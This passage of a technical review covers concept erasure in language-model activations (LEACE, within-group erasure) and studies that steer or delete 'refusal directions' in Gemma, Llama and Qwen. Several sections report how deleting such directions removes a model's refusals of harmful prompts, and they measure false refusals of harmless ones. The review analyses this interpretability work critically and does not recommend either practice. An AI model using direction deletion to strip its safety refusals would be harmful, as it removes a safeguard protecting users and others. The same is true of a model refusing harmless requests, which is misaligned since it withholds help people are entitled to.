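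Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when all the groups have the same average activation. The proof that equal averages are sufficient uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average activation. If the measure of error is convex, replacing each output with its group's average cannot increase the expected error. When the groups have the same average activation, this replacement gives every prompt the same output, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess.

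Conversely, if the averages differ, the best constant guess is not the best linear predictor, because adding a small weight along the difference between the averages lowers the cross-entropy.

Deleting a difference in means therefore achieves linear guardedness for a concept with two values, such as refused and answered. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) points out that replacing every activation with zero also achieves it. That would destroy everything else the activation contains, so researchers need a second criterion to choose among the edits that achieve guardedness.

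The guarantee also holds only for the prompts used to compute the averages. A sample's difference in means deviates somewhat from the true one, so a small difference remains on new prompts. This remaining difference tends to be larger when activations have more dimensions and smaller when the sample has more prompts.

### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

Belrose and colleagues chose the edit with the smallest average squared change to the activations, which they call least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). LEACE first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and no two directions are correlated. It then projects out the direction associated with the concept and reverses the rescaling.

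For a concept with two values, the calculation reduces to removing a multiple of one vector. If $\mu$ is the overall average activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together, and if $\Sigma$ has an inverse, then

$$x' = x - \frac{r^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}\; r.$$

LEACE and plain deletion both subtract a multiple of $r$ from an activation, but they calculate the amount differently. Plain deletion subtracts the activation's whole component along $r$. LEACE calculates the amount from the activation's projection onto $\Sigma^{-1}r$, which gives the weights of the best least-squares predictor of the concept. It therefore leaves in place the part of the component along $r$ that other features account for.

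Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with activations of two numbers. The first number is $+1$ or $-1$ and is unrelated to the concept. The concept is also $+1$ or $-1$, and the second number is the sum of the first number and the concept. The four possible activations are $(1,2)$, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,-2)$. The average activations for the two values of the concept are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so plain deletion sets the second number to zero, an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second number with a copy of the first, an average squared change of 1. Both edits hide the concept completely, but LEACE preserves the part of the second number that came from the first.

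*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that plain deletion and LEACE are the same operation if the activations have an average of zero and the identity matrix as their covariance, which means that every number varies by the same amount and none are correlated. Substituting $\mu = 0$ and $\Sigma = I$ into the LEACE formula gives $x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$, which is plain deletion. The formula gives the same result under a weaker condition, in which the overall average has no component along $r$ and variation along $r$ is uncorrelated with variation in the directions perpendicular to it. There is no particular reason to expect activations taken directly from a language model to meet either requirement.

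LEACE also leaves the averages in a different place. It preserves the overall average, so when the two groups' averages become equal, both must equal the overall one. Singh and colleagues derive yet another edit for cases where the researcher may change only the prompts that show the behaviour. The smallest change that makes the averages equal is then to subtract $r$ from each of those activations. For the earlier example, with equally large sets, the results are:

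| Edit | Behaviour average | Contrast average |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Plain deletion | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Deletion with an offset at the contrast average | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| LEACE | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Subtracting $r$ from every activation | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Subtracting $r$ only where the behaviour occurs | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

LEACE's position in this table depends on the mix of prompts. If only a tenth of the prompts showed the behaviour, both averages would move to $(2.2, 3)$.

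### Does the smaller edit help in practice?

In the most extensive test of LEACE in language models, Belrose and colleagues erased the distinction between nouns, verbs and other word classes at the input to every layer, fitting each layer's edit after applying the earlier ones. They measured how well the models predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with SAL, an orthogonal projection that has no offset and does not account for correlations between features. For a two-valued concept, SAL is the same as deleting the difference in means.

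In LLaMA 7B, the error was 0.69 both without intervention and after erasing random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with the projection, which is worse than the 2.90 a predictor would score using only token frequencies. Both edits removed all the linearly readable information about parts of speech, so Belrose and colleagues attribute the projection's extra damage to the loss of other useful features. A researcher who used only the projection would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. The same could happen with refusal, though deleting one direction is likely to do less damage than these experiments, which removed many at each layer.

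The projection had one advantage over LEACE in that it can never make an activation longer. With LEACE, activations at some layers of some models grew until the output failed. Belrose and colleagues solved this by blending LEACE with the projection at those layers.

Gaintseva and colleagues compared the two ways of measuring the component in Llama-2 7B. They wanted to turn toxic text into helpful text, so they reversed the component by subtracting more than all of it. An AI judge scored how well the model could still write about four unrelated subjects, including mathematics and politeness. The unmodified model scored 8.46 out of 10, and subtracting three times the component barely changed the score with either method. At five times the component, the score fell to 3.11 with the plain method but was 8.47 with the method based on LEACE. Accounting for correlations therefore mattered only for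 very strong edits, and ordinary deletion subtracts the component only once.

In preliminary experiments by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE did not improve control over refusals and often reduced it. One possible reason is that its target, the overall average, lies between answering and refusing when the prompts are mixed, as $(3,3)$ does in the table. The smallest edit does not necessarily produce a clear answer.

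LEACE also needs far more data than a difference in means, because it requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has millions of entries when activations have thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues computed their difference in means from 256 prompts. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to estimate how activations vary with a concept and 50,000 to estimate the covariance.

### Hidden from linear predictors but still present

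Linear guardedness concerns averages, and two sets with the same average can differ in other ways. In the example, the second number averages 3 in both sets. Suppose it is 3 on every contrast prompt, but 1 on half of the behaviour prompts and 5 on the other half. After the first number is deleted, no linear predictor can tell the sets apart, but a predictor that checks how far the second number is from 3 separates them perfectly.

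Because language models are nonlinear, a deleted concept could still influence the output despite linear guardedness. For example, a unit in a later layer that responds only to values above 4 would react to half of the behaviour prompts and none of the contrast prompts.

In practice, nonlinear predictors can readily recover a sensitive attribute from activations edited by linear methods, which *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes as a standing weakness of those methods. When removing the nonlinear traces too, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) could make a concept steadily harder to recover only by keeping fewer and fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.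 In the worst case, a network could store a concept in encrypted form.

A concept can also remain readable after an edit changes its effect on the model. If an edit shrinks a component to one hundredth of its size, a newly fitted predictor can compensate by multiplying its weight by 100. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) proves a general version of this for filters that shrink components without removing them. The model's later layers, however, keep their original weights and receive a much weaker signal. The same paper reports that LEACE reduced linear readability in language models. It limits its conclusion to readability because the experiment generated no responses after the erasure.

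Belrose and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, uses parts of speech most at a different layer from those where they are easiest to read. They erased information about parts of speech at one layer at a time. This had a mild effect on BERT's predictions up to layer 8 and the greatest effect at layer 11, whereas earlier work had found parts of speech easiest to read at earlier layers.

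Even if erasure removes a concept's influence, the model may not behave as the researcher wanted. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text, which might produce toxic text more often because it has lost the information it would need to avoid it. Similarly, a model whose refusal direction has been deleted might answer everything, refuse at random or respond in some other way.

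### When a behaviour goes with a subject

The prompts that show a behaviour often differ from the contrast set in other ways too. Suppose 80 percent of the requests a model falsely refuses are programming questions and the rest are household questions, but only 20 percent of the requests it answers are programming questions. The association between refusal and subject is the difference between these shares, 0.6.

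Suppose also that a programming question shifts the activation by $(5, 0)$ relative to a household question, and that refusal shifts it by $(0, 1)$ within either subject. The subject has a large effect and refusal a small one. The difference in means between all refused and all answered prompts is the effect of refusal plus 0.6 times the effect of the subject:

$$r = (0,1) + 0.6 \times (5,0) = (3,1).$$

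The researcher wanted to delete refusal, but this global direction mostly represents programming. Its cosine similarity is 0.95 with the subject's direction and only 0.32 with the direction for refusal within a subject. Deleting it removes a fraction of each signal's squared length equal to the squared cosine similarity, so it leaves $\sqrt{1-0.1}$, or about 95 percent, of the refusal signal within each subject and $\sqrt{1-0.9}$, or about 32 percent, of the subject signal.

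Deleting one direction from a two-dimensional space leaves a line. The table gives each group's average position on that line after deleting the global direction, and after deleting the direction for refusal within a subject:

| Prompts | Original average | After deleting (3, 1) | After deleting (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, answered | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Household, refused | (0, 1) | 0.95 | 0 |
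| Programming, answered | (5, 0) | −1.58 | 5 |
| Programming, refused | (5, 1) | −0.63 | 5 |

After the global deletion, refused and answered prompts have the same overall average, −0.32, and no linear predictor can distinguish them across the whole collection. Their averages still differ by 0.95 among programming questions, and by the same amount among household questions. The overall averages match because two differences cancel. Within each group, refused prompts lie higher on the line than answered ones, but programming questions, which lie lower than household questions, are more common among the refused prompts.

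He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that no choice of edit avoids this problem. Take any linear score computed from the edited activations, and suppose that within each subject its average is the same for refused and answered prompts. Call this average $g_1$ for programming and $g_0$ for household questions. If programming makes up a share $\pi_R$ of the refused prompts and $\pi_A$ of the answered ones, the average score is $g_0 + \pi_R(g_1 - g_0)$ over all refused prompts and $g_0 + \pi_A(g_1-g_0)$ over all answered ones. The gap between them is

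$$(\pi_R - \pi_A)(g_1 - g_0).$$

Global guardedness requires the gap to be zero. The first factor, the association, is not zero, so $g_1$ must equal $g_0$ and the score cannot distinguish programming from household questions. If a globally guarded linear score does distinguish them, it must differ between refused and answered prompts within at least one subject. When a behaviour and a subject are associated, a researcher can hide the behaviour globally or within every subject, but cannot do both while keeping a linear signal for the subject.

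The same conflict applies to nonlinear erasure. If the edited activations contain no information about refusal overall but still contain some about the subject, they must also contain some about refusal within at least one subject. He et al. identify this as a version of a known conflict in fair classification between making predictions independent of a person's group and making them independent of group among people with the same true outcome.

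A global direction can miss part of the refusal signal even when both sets contain the same mix of subjects. Suppose refusal shifts household prompts by $(1,0)$ and programming prompts by $(0,1)$. With equal numbers of each, the global difference is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and deleting that direction leaves 71 percent of the refusal signal in both subjects. He et al. show that LEACE has the same limitation, because it removes only one direction for a two-valued concept and so cannot eliminate two signals that point in different directions. How much a global direction misses therefore depends partly on whether different kinds of refusal share a direction.

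### Deleting within each group

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), a method from He and colleagues, instead changes the goal of the edit. It computes the difference between the concept's two values separately within each group, then removes the space spanned by the resulting vectors, which has at most two dimensions when there are two groups. The "task" is whatever the activations should remain useful for. Like LEACE, TC-LEACE adjusts for correlations and makes the smallest change that meets its goal. Fitting it requires knowing each prompt's group, but the same edit then applies to every prompt without identifying its group.

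In the example, refusal has the same effect in both subjects, so deleting $(0,1)$ is enough. The last column of the table shows that refused and answered prompts then coincide within each subject, while the subjects remain 5 apart. Refused prompts still have an average position of 4 and answered ones of 1, because refused prompts are more often about programming. A linear predictor can therefore use the subject to guess whether the model refused, but the activations do not improve that guess.

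Balancing the prompts has the same effect in this simple case. If programming questions make up half of the refused set and half of the contrast set, the subject's contribution cancels and the difference in means is $(0,1)$. Balancing only the refused set would not be enough. If refusal has a different direction in each subject, a fully balanced set gives only the average of the two directions, whereas TC-LEACE removes both.

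He and colleagues tested the method on image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and not on language models. Their main data were 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had treatment. The two go together closely: 88 percent of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11 percent of those without, an association of 0.77. The researchers fitted each edit on some patients and tested it on others. They measured readability by the AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5, with these results for an encoder trained on X-rays:

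| What the predictor detects | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis (linear or nonlinear predictor) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis (linear predictor) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung (linear predictor) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung (nonlinear predictor) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

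After LEACE, the tube remained detectable among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, even though the edit had passed two common checks. In the first, a linear predictor tested on the images used to fit the edit scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. In the second, a predictor given only the edited numbers for new images reached 0.804 for the tube. This was less than the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone, so the numbers seemed to add no information beyond the diagnosis.

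LEACE also made collapsed lungs harder for a linear predictor to detect, reducing the AUC by 0.176. TC-LEACE hid the tube about as well but reduced the AUC by only 0.042. Much of the damage from LEACE followed the pattern in the worked example, where the refused programming questions end up closer to the answered household questions than the answered programming questions do. In the X-rays, collapsed lungs with a tube were easier to detect than those without one before LEACE, and harder afterwards. A nonlinear predictor still detected collapsed lungs nearly as well, so LEACE had hidden the diagnosis from linear predictors without removing it.

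After TC-LEACE, nonlinear predictors could still detect the tube, and a linear predictor detected it slightly better than after LEACE. The linear result appears to be due to a shortage of data, since only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube without a collapsed lung. He and colleagues checked this by including the test images when they fitted the edit. A linear predictor then scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, close to guessing, but 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, so more data would not have solved the problem with LEACE.

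Another method subtracts the global difference in means from the images that have a tube. For the same encoder, this made the tube easier to predict within diagnosis groups, raising a nonlinear predictor's AUC from 0.877 to 0.944. The worked example shows how this can happen. Subtracting $(3,1)$ from the refused prompts changes the difference within each subject from $(0,1)$ to $(-3,0)$, which is three times as large. A researcher who steers only the refused prompts with a global vector would make the same mistake.

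He and colleagues also tested how the results depend on the association between attributes, using photographs of celebrities' faces, 85 pairs of attributes and four encoders. The associations ranged from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, the hidden attribute could still be detected among faces that shared the other attribute, with average AUCs between 0.860 and 0.900. At least 91.5 percent of the original advantage over guessing remained. Most of the remaining advantage was nonlinear. For CLIP, one of the encoders, a linear predictor had an average AUC of only 0.579, and 0.619 for the third of the pairs with the strongest associations.

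In that third, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss LEACE caused when a linear predictor compared faces that differed in the hidden attribute. For the weakest associations, TC-LEACE was very slightly worse, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. A within-group edit is therefore worth the extra labels mainly when the association is strong.

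An older result suggests that the conflict also arises in text. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies and then used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession, which is associated with gender. They measured how much more often the classifier was right for one gender than for the other among people in the same profession. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the erasure. It rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the edited activations, although no linear predictor could recover gender from them across all the biographies used for fitting.

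## Directions built from different kinds of refusal

A global direction misses more when the directions for different kinds of refusal are less closely aligned. In the most direct comparison, Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, then tested the effects of steering with each direction and of deleting it. The directions point different ways. Steering with almost any of them makes a model refuse nearly everything, but deleting most of them barely reduces refusals. Joad and colleagues conclude that all refusals share a core set of features and that each kind adds its own. Some of their evidence supports this, but the main figures for the pooled direction do not come from the balanced samples that the paper describes.

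### Eleven sets of prompts

The prompts come from four public collections and cover four reasons for declining:

| Reason | Sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Safety or content policy | Core safety (from WildGuardMix); hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice (SorryBench); safety (CoCoNot) |
| Capability limits | Unsupported requests, such as transcribing audio, and humanising ones, which assume the model has a body (CoCoNot) |
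| Missing information | Incomplete and indeterminate requests (CoCoNot) |
| False refusal | XSTest |

For each set, Joad and colleagues computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that should be refused and 32 harmless requests. The harmless requests came from a shared WildGuardMix pool for ten of the sets, and from XSTest itself for the XSTest set. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B.

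The XSTest direction is labelled as a direction for false refusal, but it is probably a direction for harm, measured against harmless requests with similar wording. XSTest contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, many of which resemble unsafe ones. The main text describes the set as harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse, but the appendix contrasts the unsafe requests with the safe ones. The counts support the appendix, because the set had 128 prompts to draw from and the researchers found only a few dozen XSTest prompts that the model falsely refused.

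In a separate check on Gemma, Joad and colleagues built a direction for false refusal from harmless requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Its cosine similarity with the direction for refused harmful requests was only about 0.10. (Some methods for correcting false refusals rely on this difference and first remove whatever the two directions share.) They infer that the direction from harmful prompts reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless requests rather than refusal in general. The same caution applies to the other sets, since each direction separates kinds of request as well as kinds of response.

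### How closely the directions align

On Gemma, the cosine similarities between directions range from −0.06 to 0.92. Joad and colleagues call values of 0.4 to 0.6 typical, but only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range. The published similarities give these averages:

| Pairs of directions | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Within the six safety sets | 0.77 | 0.51 to 0.92 |
| Within the four capability and missing-information sets | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
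| Between those two groups | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| XSTest and the safety sets | 0.55 | 0.39 to 0.72 |
| XSTest and the capability and missing-information sets | 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.24 |

Random variation between prompts does not explain the differences. When the researchers drew repeated samples of 32 prompts from the same kind of refusal, the resulting directions had an average similarity of at least 0.97 for every individual kind. These figures are somewhat inflated for the smallest sets, because two samples of 32 from a pool of 50 must share at least 14 prompts. Using up to 128 prompts per set also changed the steering results by no more than four percentage points.

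A cosine similarity of 0.5 between two directions is harder to interpret when they share a contrast set. If the average activations for two kinds of refusal and for the contrast set are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The lines from the contrast average to the two refusal averages then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. Two kinds of refusal can therefore reach this typical value even if they are no closer to each other than either is to ordinary requests. XSTest has a different contrast set, which may be one reason its similarities with the capability and missing-information sets are so low.

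The collection that the prompts came from also seems to matter, although Joad and colleagues point out that CoCoNot's safety prompts cluster with the safety prompts from other collections. The CoCoNot safety direction has an average similarity of 0.64 with the four other CoCoNot directions, while the core safety direction, from WildGuardMix, averages 0.24 with the same four. The CoCoNot safety direction is also slightly closer to the direction for indeterminate requests (0.72) than to core safety (0.66). The core safety prompts and the contrast set both come from WildGuardMix, so features typical of that collection cancel out of the core safety direction but not out of the CoCoNot and SorryBench directions.

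### Steering raises every kind of refusal

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the highest strength, steering with each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 98 percent of the harmful prompts and between 88 and 100 percent of the harmless ones. The researchers compare this to a single knob that turns refusal up regardless of the direction used.

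Differences between the directions are hard to see when results are near 100 percent. At 30 percent of that strength, the six safety directions made Gemma refuse 56 to 82 percent of the harmless prompts, compared with 38 to 40 percent for the capability and missing-information directions. Gemma refused more than 90 percent of the harmful prompts with all of these directions. The paper's appendix describes the near-identical results as the limit of curves that differ at moderate strengths.

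The lower end of the curves is uncertain. Joad and colleagues write that both refusal rates start at 50 percent and rise, but at the weakest setting in their Gemma results, the model refused only 20 to 29 percent of harmless prompts. Either a slight push towards refusal roughly halved the false refusals, or the two measurements are not comparable.

The other models also had exceptions. In Llama, the direction for incomplete requests raised refusal to only 65 percent of harmful prompts and 70 percent of harmless ones. Qwen normally refused a set of 25 harmful prompts, but when steered with the same kind of direction, it stopped refusing 60 percent of them.

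The directions differ more in the reasons a steered model gives for refusing. An AI judge sorted the responses to those 25 prompts by whether they appealed to safety, to the model's limits or to an unclear request. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction for humanising requests, every refusal cited what an AI model is unable to do. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76 percent cited an unclear request, and with the safety directions most refusals cited safety. Llama followed the pattern less closely. Even with the humanising direction, its most common reason was safety, at 48 percent.

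The cosine similarities help explain why directions that have similar effects when added can have different effects when deleted. At a similarity of 0.47, adding 100 units along one direction also adds 47 along the other, and a researcher can steer harder to make up the difference. Deleting one direction at the same similarity leaves 88 percent of the length of a signal along the other, and the researcher cannot increase the strength of the deletion to remove more.

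### Most single-kind directions have little effect when deleted

For deletion, Joad and colleagues combined held-out prompts from all 11 sets into one test pool of 227 to 256 prompts per model. They removed each direction at every layer and counted how many refusals disappeared. The appendix gives these percentages:

| Deleted direction | Qwen 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety | 12.5 | 1.8 | 14.1 |
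| CoCoNot safety | 59.5 | 0.4 | 32.0 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 14.1 | 39.1 |
| XSTest | 91.8 | 1.3 | 39.8 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.9 to 8.2 | 0.0 to 3.1 | 14.5 to 22.3 |
| Balanced sample of all 11 sets (average of five samples) | 35.0 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| Curated safety prompts | 87.1 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

The XSTest direction in Qwen is the largest exception among the single-kind directions, though the paper's main text gives its figure as 73.5 percent. XSTest's harmless prompts resemble its unsafe ones, so more of the difference in topic and wording cancels, which may explain part of the direction's success. But the XSTest direction had almost no effect in Gemma, so a well-matched contrast set is not enough.

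In the Gemma results, no direction built from a single set of prompts generalises, and these directions also fail on prompts like their own. The direction for incomplete requests removed none of the refusals of capability and missing-information requests, and the core safety direction removed 2.5 percent of the refusals on safety prompts and XSTest. Joad and colleagues treat the failure to generalise as strong evidence that refusal involves several directions. But if each kind of refusal depended on its own direction, deleting it should at least affect that kind. The results fit better with a problem in how these directions were estimated, or with a model that has several ways to produce the same refusal.

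Llama's figures are probably too high. The test used prompts that a small Qwen model had refused, so Llama may have answered some of them before any deletion. This would explain why even the least effective directions appear to remove about 14 percent of its refusals.

### A safety direction that does work

The main text's claim that deleting the safety direction makes safety-style refusals collapse seems to contradict the table, but it is based on a separate test with 47 harmful and 47 harmless prompts from each set. Gemma had refused all the harmful prompts before the deletion. Afterwards, refusals fell to between 0 and 15 percent on the six safety sets, but only to between 34 and 45 percent on the capability and missing-information sets.

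The deleted direction behaves more like the direction from curated safety prompts, which removed 95.7 percent of Gemma's refusals on safety prompts and XSTest, than like the core safety direction from the table. It can't be the core safety direction, because that one removed less than 2 percent of Gemma's refusals. So a direction built from safety prompts can remove most safety refusals, but most directions built from a single safety set did not.

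Joad and colleagues infer from the refusals that remained that capability and missing-information requests involve further components. The other two models fit this less well. After the same kind of deletion, Llama refused only 11 percent of the incomplete requests but 43 percent of CoCoNot's safety prompts. (The researchers had chosen these prompts by Gemma's refusals, so Llama's original rate is unknown.)

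Some requests also can't be fulfilled as written. If a user asks for a summary of an attached article but attaches nothing, even a model with no tendency to refuse would have to ask for the article or make one up. The classifier that counted refusals can treat such a reply as a refusal. In one validation example, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner and the model asked what food the friend liked. The classifier labelled this a refusal, while the human annotators disagreed with one another. Where the annotators did agree, the classifier matched them on 96.3 percent of responses, compared with 90.0 percent for counting stock phrases. The ambiguous cases are concentrated in the same kinds of request for which refusals seemed to remain after deletion.

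### What the pooled figures measure

The main text reports that deleting a direction built by drawing on all 11 sets in turn removed 87.1 percent of refusals in Qwen, 69.5 percent in Llama and 81.1 percent in Gemma. The appendix attributes the same figures to other directions. The Qwen figure comes from the curated prompts, which are all from WildGuardMix, so that direction was not pooled across sets. The Llama and Gemma figures come from samples that the researchers drew from the different sets but also filtered, and each is the best of five attempts.

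The unfiltered balanced samples contained three prompts from each set. Deleting their directions removed an average of 35.0 percent of refusals in Qwen, 37.9 percent in Llama and 45.8 percent in Gemma across five samples. The result depended heavily on which prompts were in the sample, ranging from 16.8 to 63.8 percent in Qwen. With five prompts per set, the averages were lower, at 27.0, 29.6 and 43.3 percent. In a fourth, smaller model, Qwen 1.8B, the average with three prompts per set was 78.9 percent.

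Pooling still did better than choosing a single kind of refusal at random. The 11 single-kind directions removed an average of 21 percent of refusals in Qwen, 23 percent in Llama and 2 percent in Gemma. But three of them outperformed the balanced average in Qwen, and two slightly outperformed it in Llama.

It is also unclear whether the mix of refusals caused the improvement, because the contrast set changed too. The balanced, filtered and curated directions all subtract the average of the same 32 curated harmless prompts, whereas the single-kind directions use other harmless prompts. The choice of prompts can have a large effect. The core safety and curated directions both come from 32 harmful and 32 harmless WildGuardMix prompts, yet deleting the core safety direction from Gemma removed 1.8 percent of refusals, while deleting the curated direction removed 75.8 percent.

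Sampling variation should not produce such a gap. Directions from repeated WildGuardMix samples had an average similarity of 0.98, and at that similarity, deleting one direction leaves only about a fifth of a signal along the other. The rest of the gap must come from how the prompts were filtered, the contrast set or some setting of the experiment. Combining each single-kind set with the curated harmless prompts would separate the effect of the contrast set from that of pooling.

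### Why an average can remove more than one of its parts

Geometry gives one reason to expect pooling to help. Suppose the differences in means for two kinds of refusal are $r_1 = (3, 4, 0)$ and $r_2 = (3, 0, 4)$. The first number is common to both, and the other two are each specific to one kind. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 4 \times 0 + 0 \times 4}{5 \times 5} = 0.36.$$

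Deleting the direction of $r_1$ removes all of $r_1$ but leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.36^2}$, or 93 percent, of the length of $r_2$. The average of the two is $(3, 2, 2)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with each. Deleting it turns $r_1$ into $(0, 2, -2)$ and $r_2$ into $(0, -2, 2)$, leaving 57 percent of the length of each. This removes the common part and leaves half of each specific part. If the model's decision to refuse depends mainly on the common part, deleting the average could stop both kinds of refusal.

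With more kinds the benefit shrinks. For $n$ differences of equal length, each pair with cosine similarity $c$, deleting their average leaves a fraction

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}}$$

of each one. The 11 directions on Gemma have an average similarity of 0.55. If every pair had exactly that value, deleting the average would leave 64 percent of each difference, while deleting the direction for one kind would leave 84 percent of every other.

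This example does not explain why most of Gemma's single-kind directions failed even on their own kind of refusal, because in the example such a direction works perfectly on its own kind. It also does not explain why balanced samples gave such different results, or why a direction from curated safety prompts outperformed the typical balanced one. The example describes lengths in activation space rather than whether a model refuses, and a model may still refuse when 57 percent of a signal remains, or stop refusing when 93 percent remains.

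If deleting a pooled direction reduces every kind of refusal, that is only limited evidence that the kinds share a common core. The pooled direction is an average that contains part of every difference that went into it, so deleting it weakens all of them to some extent even if they have nothing in common. With 11 perpendicular differences, the deletion would shorten each by only about 5 percent, so a large effect on every kind would suggest some overlap. Deleting a direction built from only one kind of refusal gives better evidence. Deleting the curated safety direction removed 75.7 percent of Qwen's refusals of capability and missing-information requests, but only 25.0 percent of Gemma's. Safety refusals therefore seem to overlap with these other refusals much more in Qwen than in Gemma.

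### Shared features and specific ones

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions have similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. Each feature has its own direction, so two different refusal directions can combine many of the same features in different amounts.

For each set of prompts, the researchers compared how often each feature was active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts that it answered. They then averaged the directions of the ten features with the largest difference to get another steering direction. In Gemma, steering with this direction raised the refusal rate to 71 to 100 percent on harmful prompts and 65 to 100 percent on harmless ones, depending on the set. Ten random features had a much weaker effect. Llama, when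 steered with the features for crime, refused 98 percent of the harmless prompts but only 59 percent of the harmful ones, which does not look like a uniform increase in refusal.

The researchers then listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each set and looked for those on all 11 lists. They describe a core of common features and a long tail of features specific to particular subjects or styles, such as requests for visual art or replies that express confusion.

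The size of the core, the set of features that appear on every list, is uncertain because the paper gives two incompatible counts. One is 421 to 591 features, depending on the layer. The other is 878 to 893, which is impossible because some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features.

A large overlap between two lists is also limited evidence that their directions are similar. At layer 20, the lists for XSTest and for incomplete requests share 849 features, yet the two directions have a cosine similarity of −0.06. This can happen because the lists record how often each feature is active but not how strongly. Only a few features are active on any one token, and all the measurements come from the token before the answer, so many entries in a list of 1,000 may differ very little between refused and answered prompts. Most lists also share the same harmless prompts, which increases the overlap.

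A feature can be more active during refusals without causing them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke one refusal direction down into features for tone, including hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one of them, which writes the opening word of a refusal, accounted for the causal effect. A core of several hundred features could likewise contain only a few that cause refusals.

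Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label each feature from the 20 prompts that activated it most. It labelled one feature as being about missing input when the prompts came from all the collections, harmful software and privacy when they were about crime, and translating attached media when they were unsupported requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that the feature's meaning depends on context. But the label would change with the prompts even if the feature responded to something common to all of them, because the researchers showed GPT-4 examples from only one set at a time.

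### Topic, and the choice of layer

The 11 sets differ in subject as well as in the reason for refusing. To check whether subject explains the differences between the directions, Joad and colleagues had a language model assign each prompt to one of 18 domains. Politics and law appeared in all 11 sets, technology and health in ten each, and the largest domain made up only 12 percent of the prompts. They conclude that domain alone can't account for the differences. That is reasonable, but two sets can cover the same domains in very different proportions, and a difference in means depends on those proportions.

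The researchers also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then built new directions from them and used these to steer Gemma. When safety prompts were rewritten as requests beyond the model's capabilities, refusals that cited capability rose from 6 to 26 of 50. Two other rewritings of safety prompts had no such effect. Three rewritings the other way, toward safety refusals, raised the number of refusals that cited safety from 26 to between 30 and 33, a change that chance could explain. The starting numbers come from the unsteered model, so showing that the rewriting mattered would require comparing the new directions with directions built from the original prompts.

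The choice of layer may also explain some of the differences. Arditi and colleagues searched for the best layer and token for each direction, but Joad and colleagues used one setting for all 11 directions in a given model. For Llama and Qwen, they chose the deletion setting by testing different layers. The only setting they give for Gemma is layer 20, where they also steered. A direction for incomplete requests that has no effect when taken from that layer might work if taken from another. *Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs*, a forum post about much smaller experiments, suggests that the components for different kinds of refusal are in different layers. It also reports that deleting a direction built from safety prompts did not remove refusals on policy grounds.

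### Other comparisons between kinds of refusal

Directions for different kinds of refusal look more alike when the prompts are matched more closely. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* used 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. In each group, one prompt asks about something the model cannot know, such as a fictional person, and another asks for something it should not provide. The other two are closely matched versions of these that the model can answer. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. For Gemma 2 9B the value was 0.71, compared with an average of 0.47 between the safety directions and the capability and missing-information directions in the study by Joad and colleagues. Each direction had its own contrast set, so the similarity does not come from subtracting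 the same average from both.

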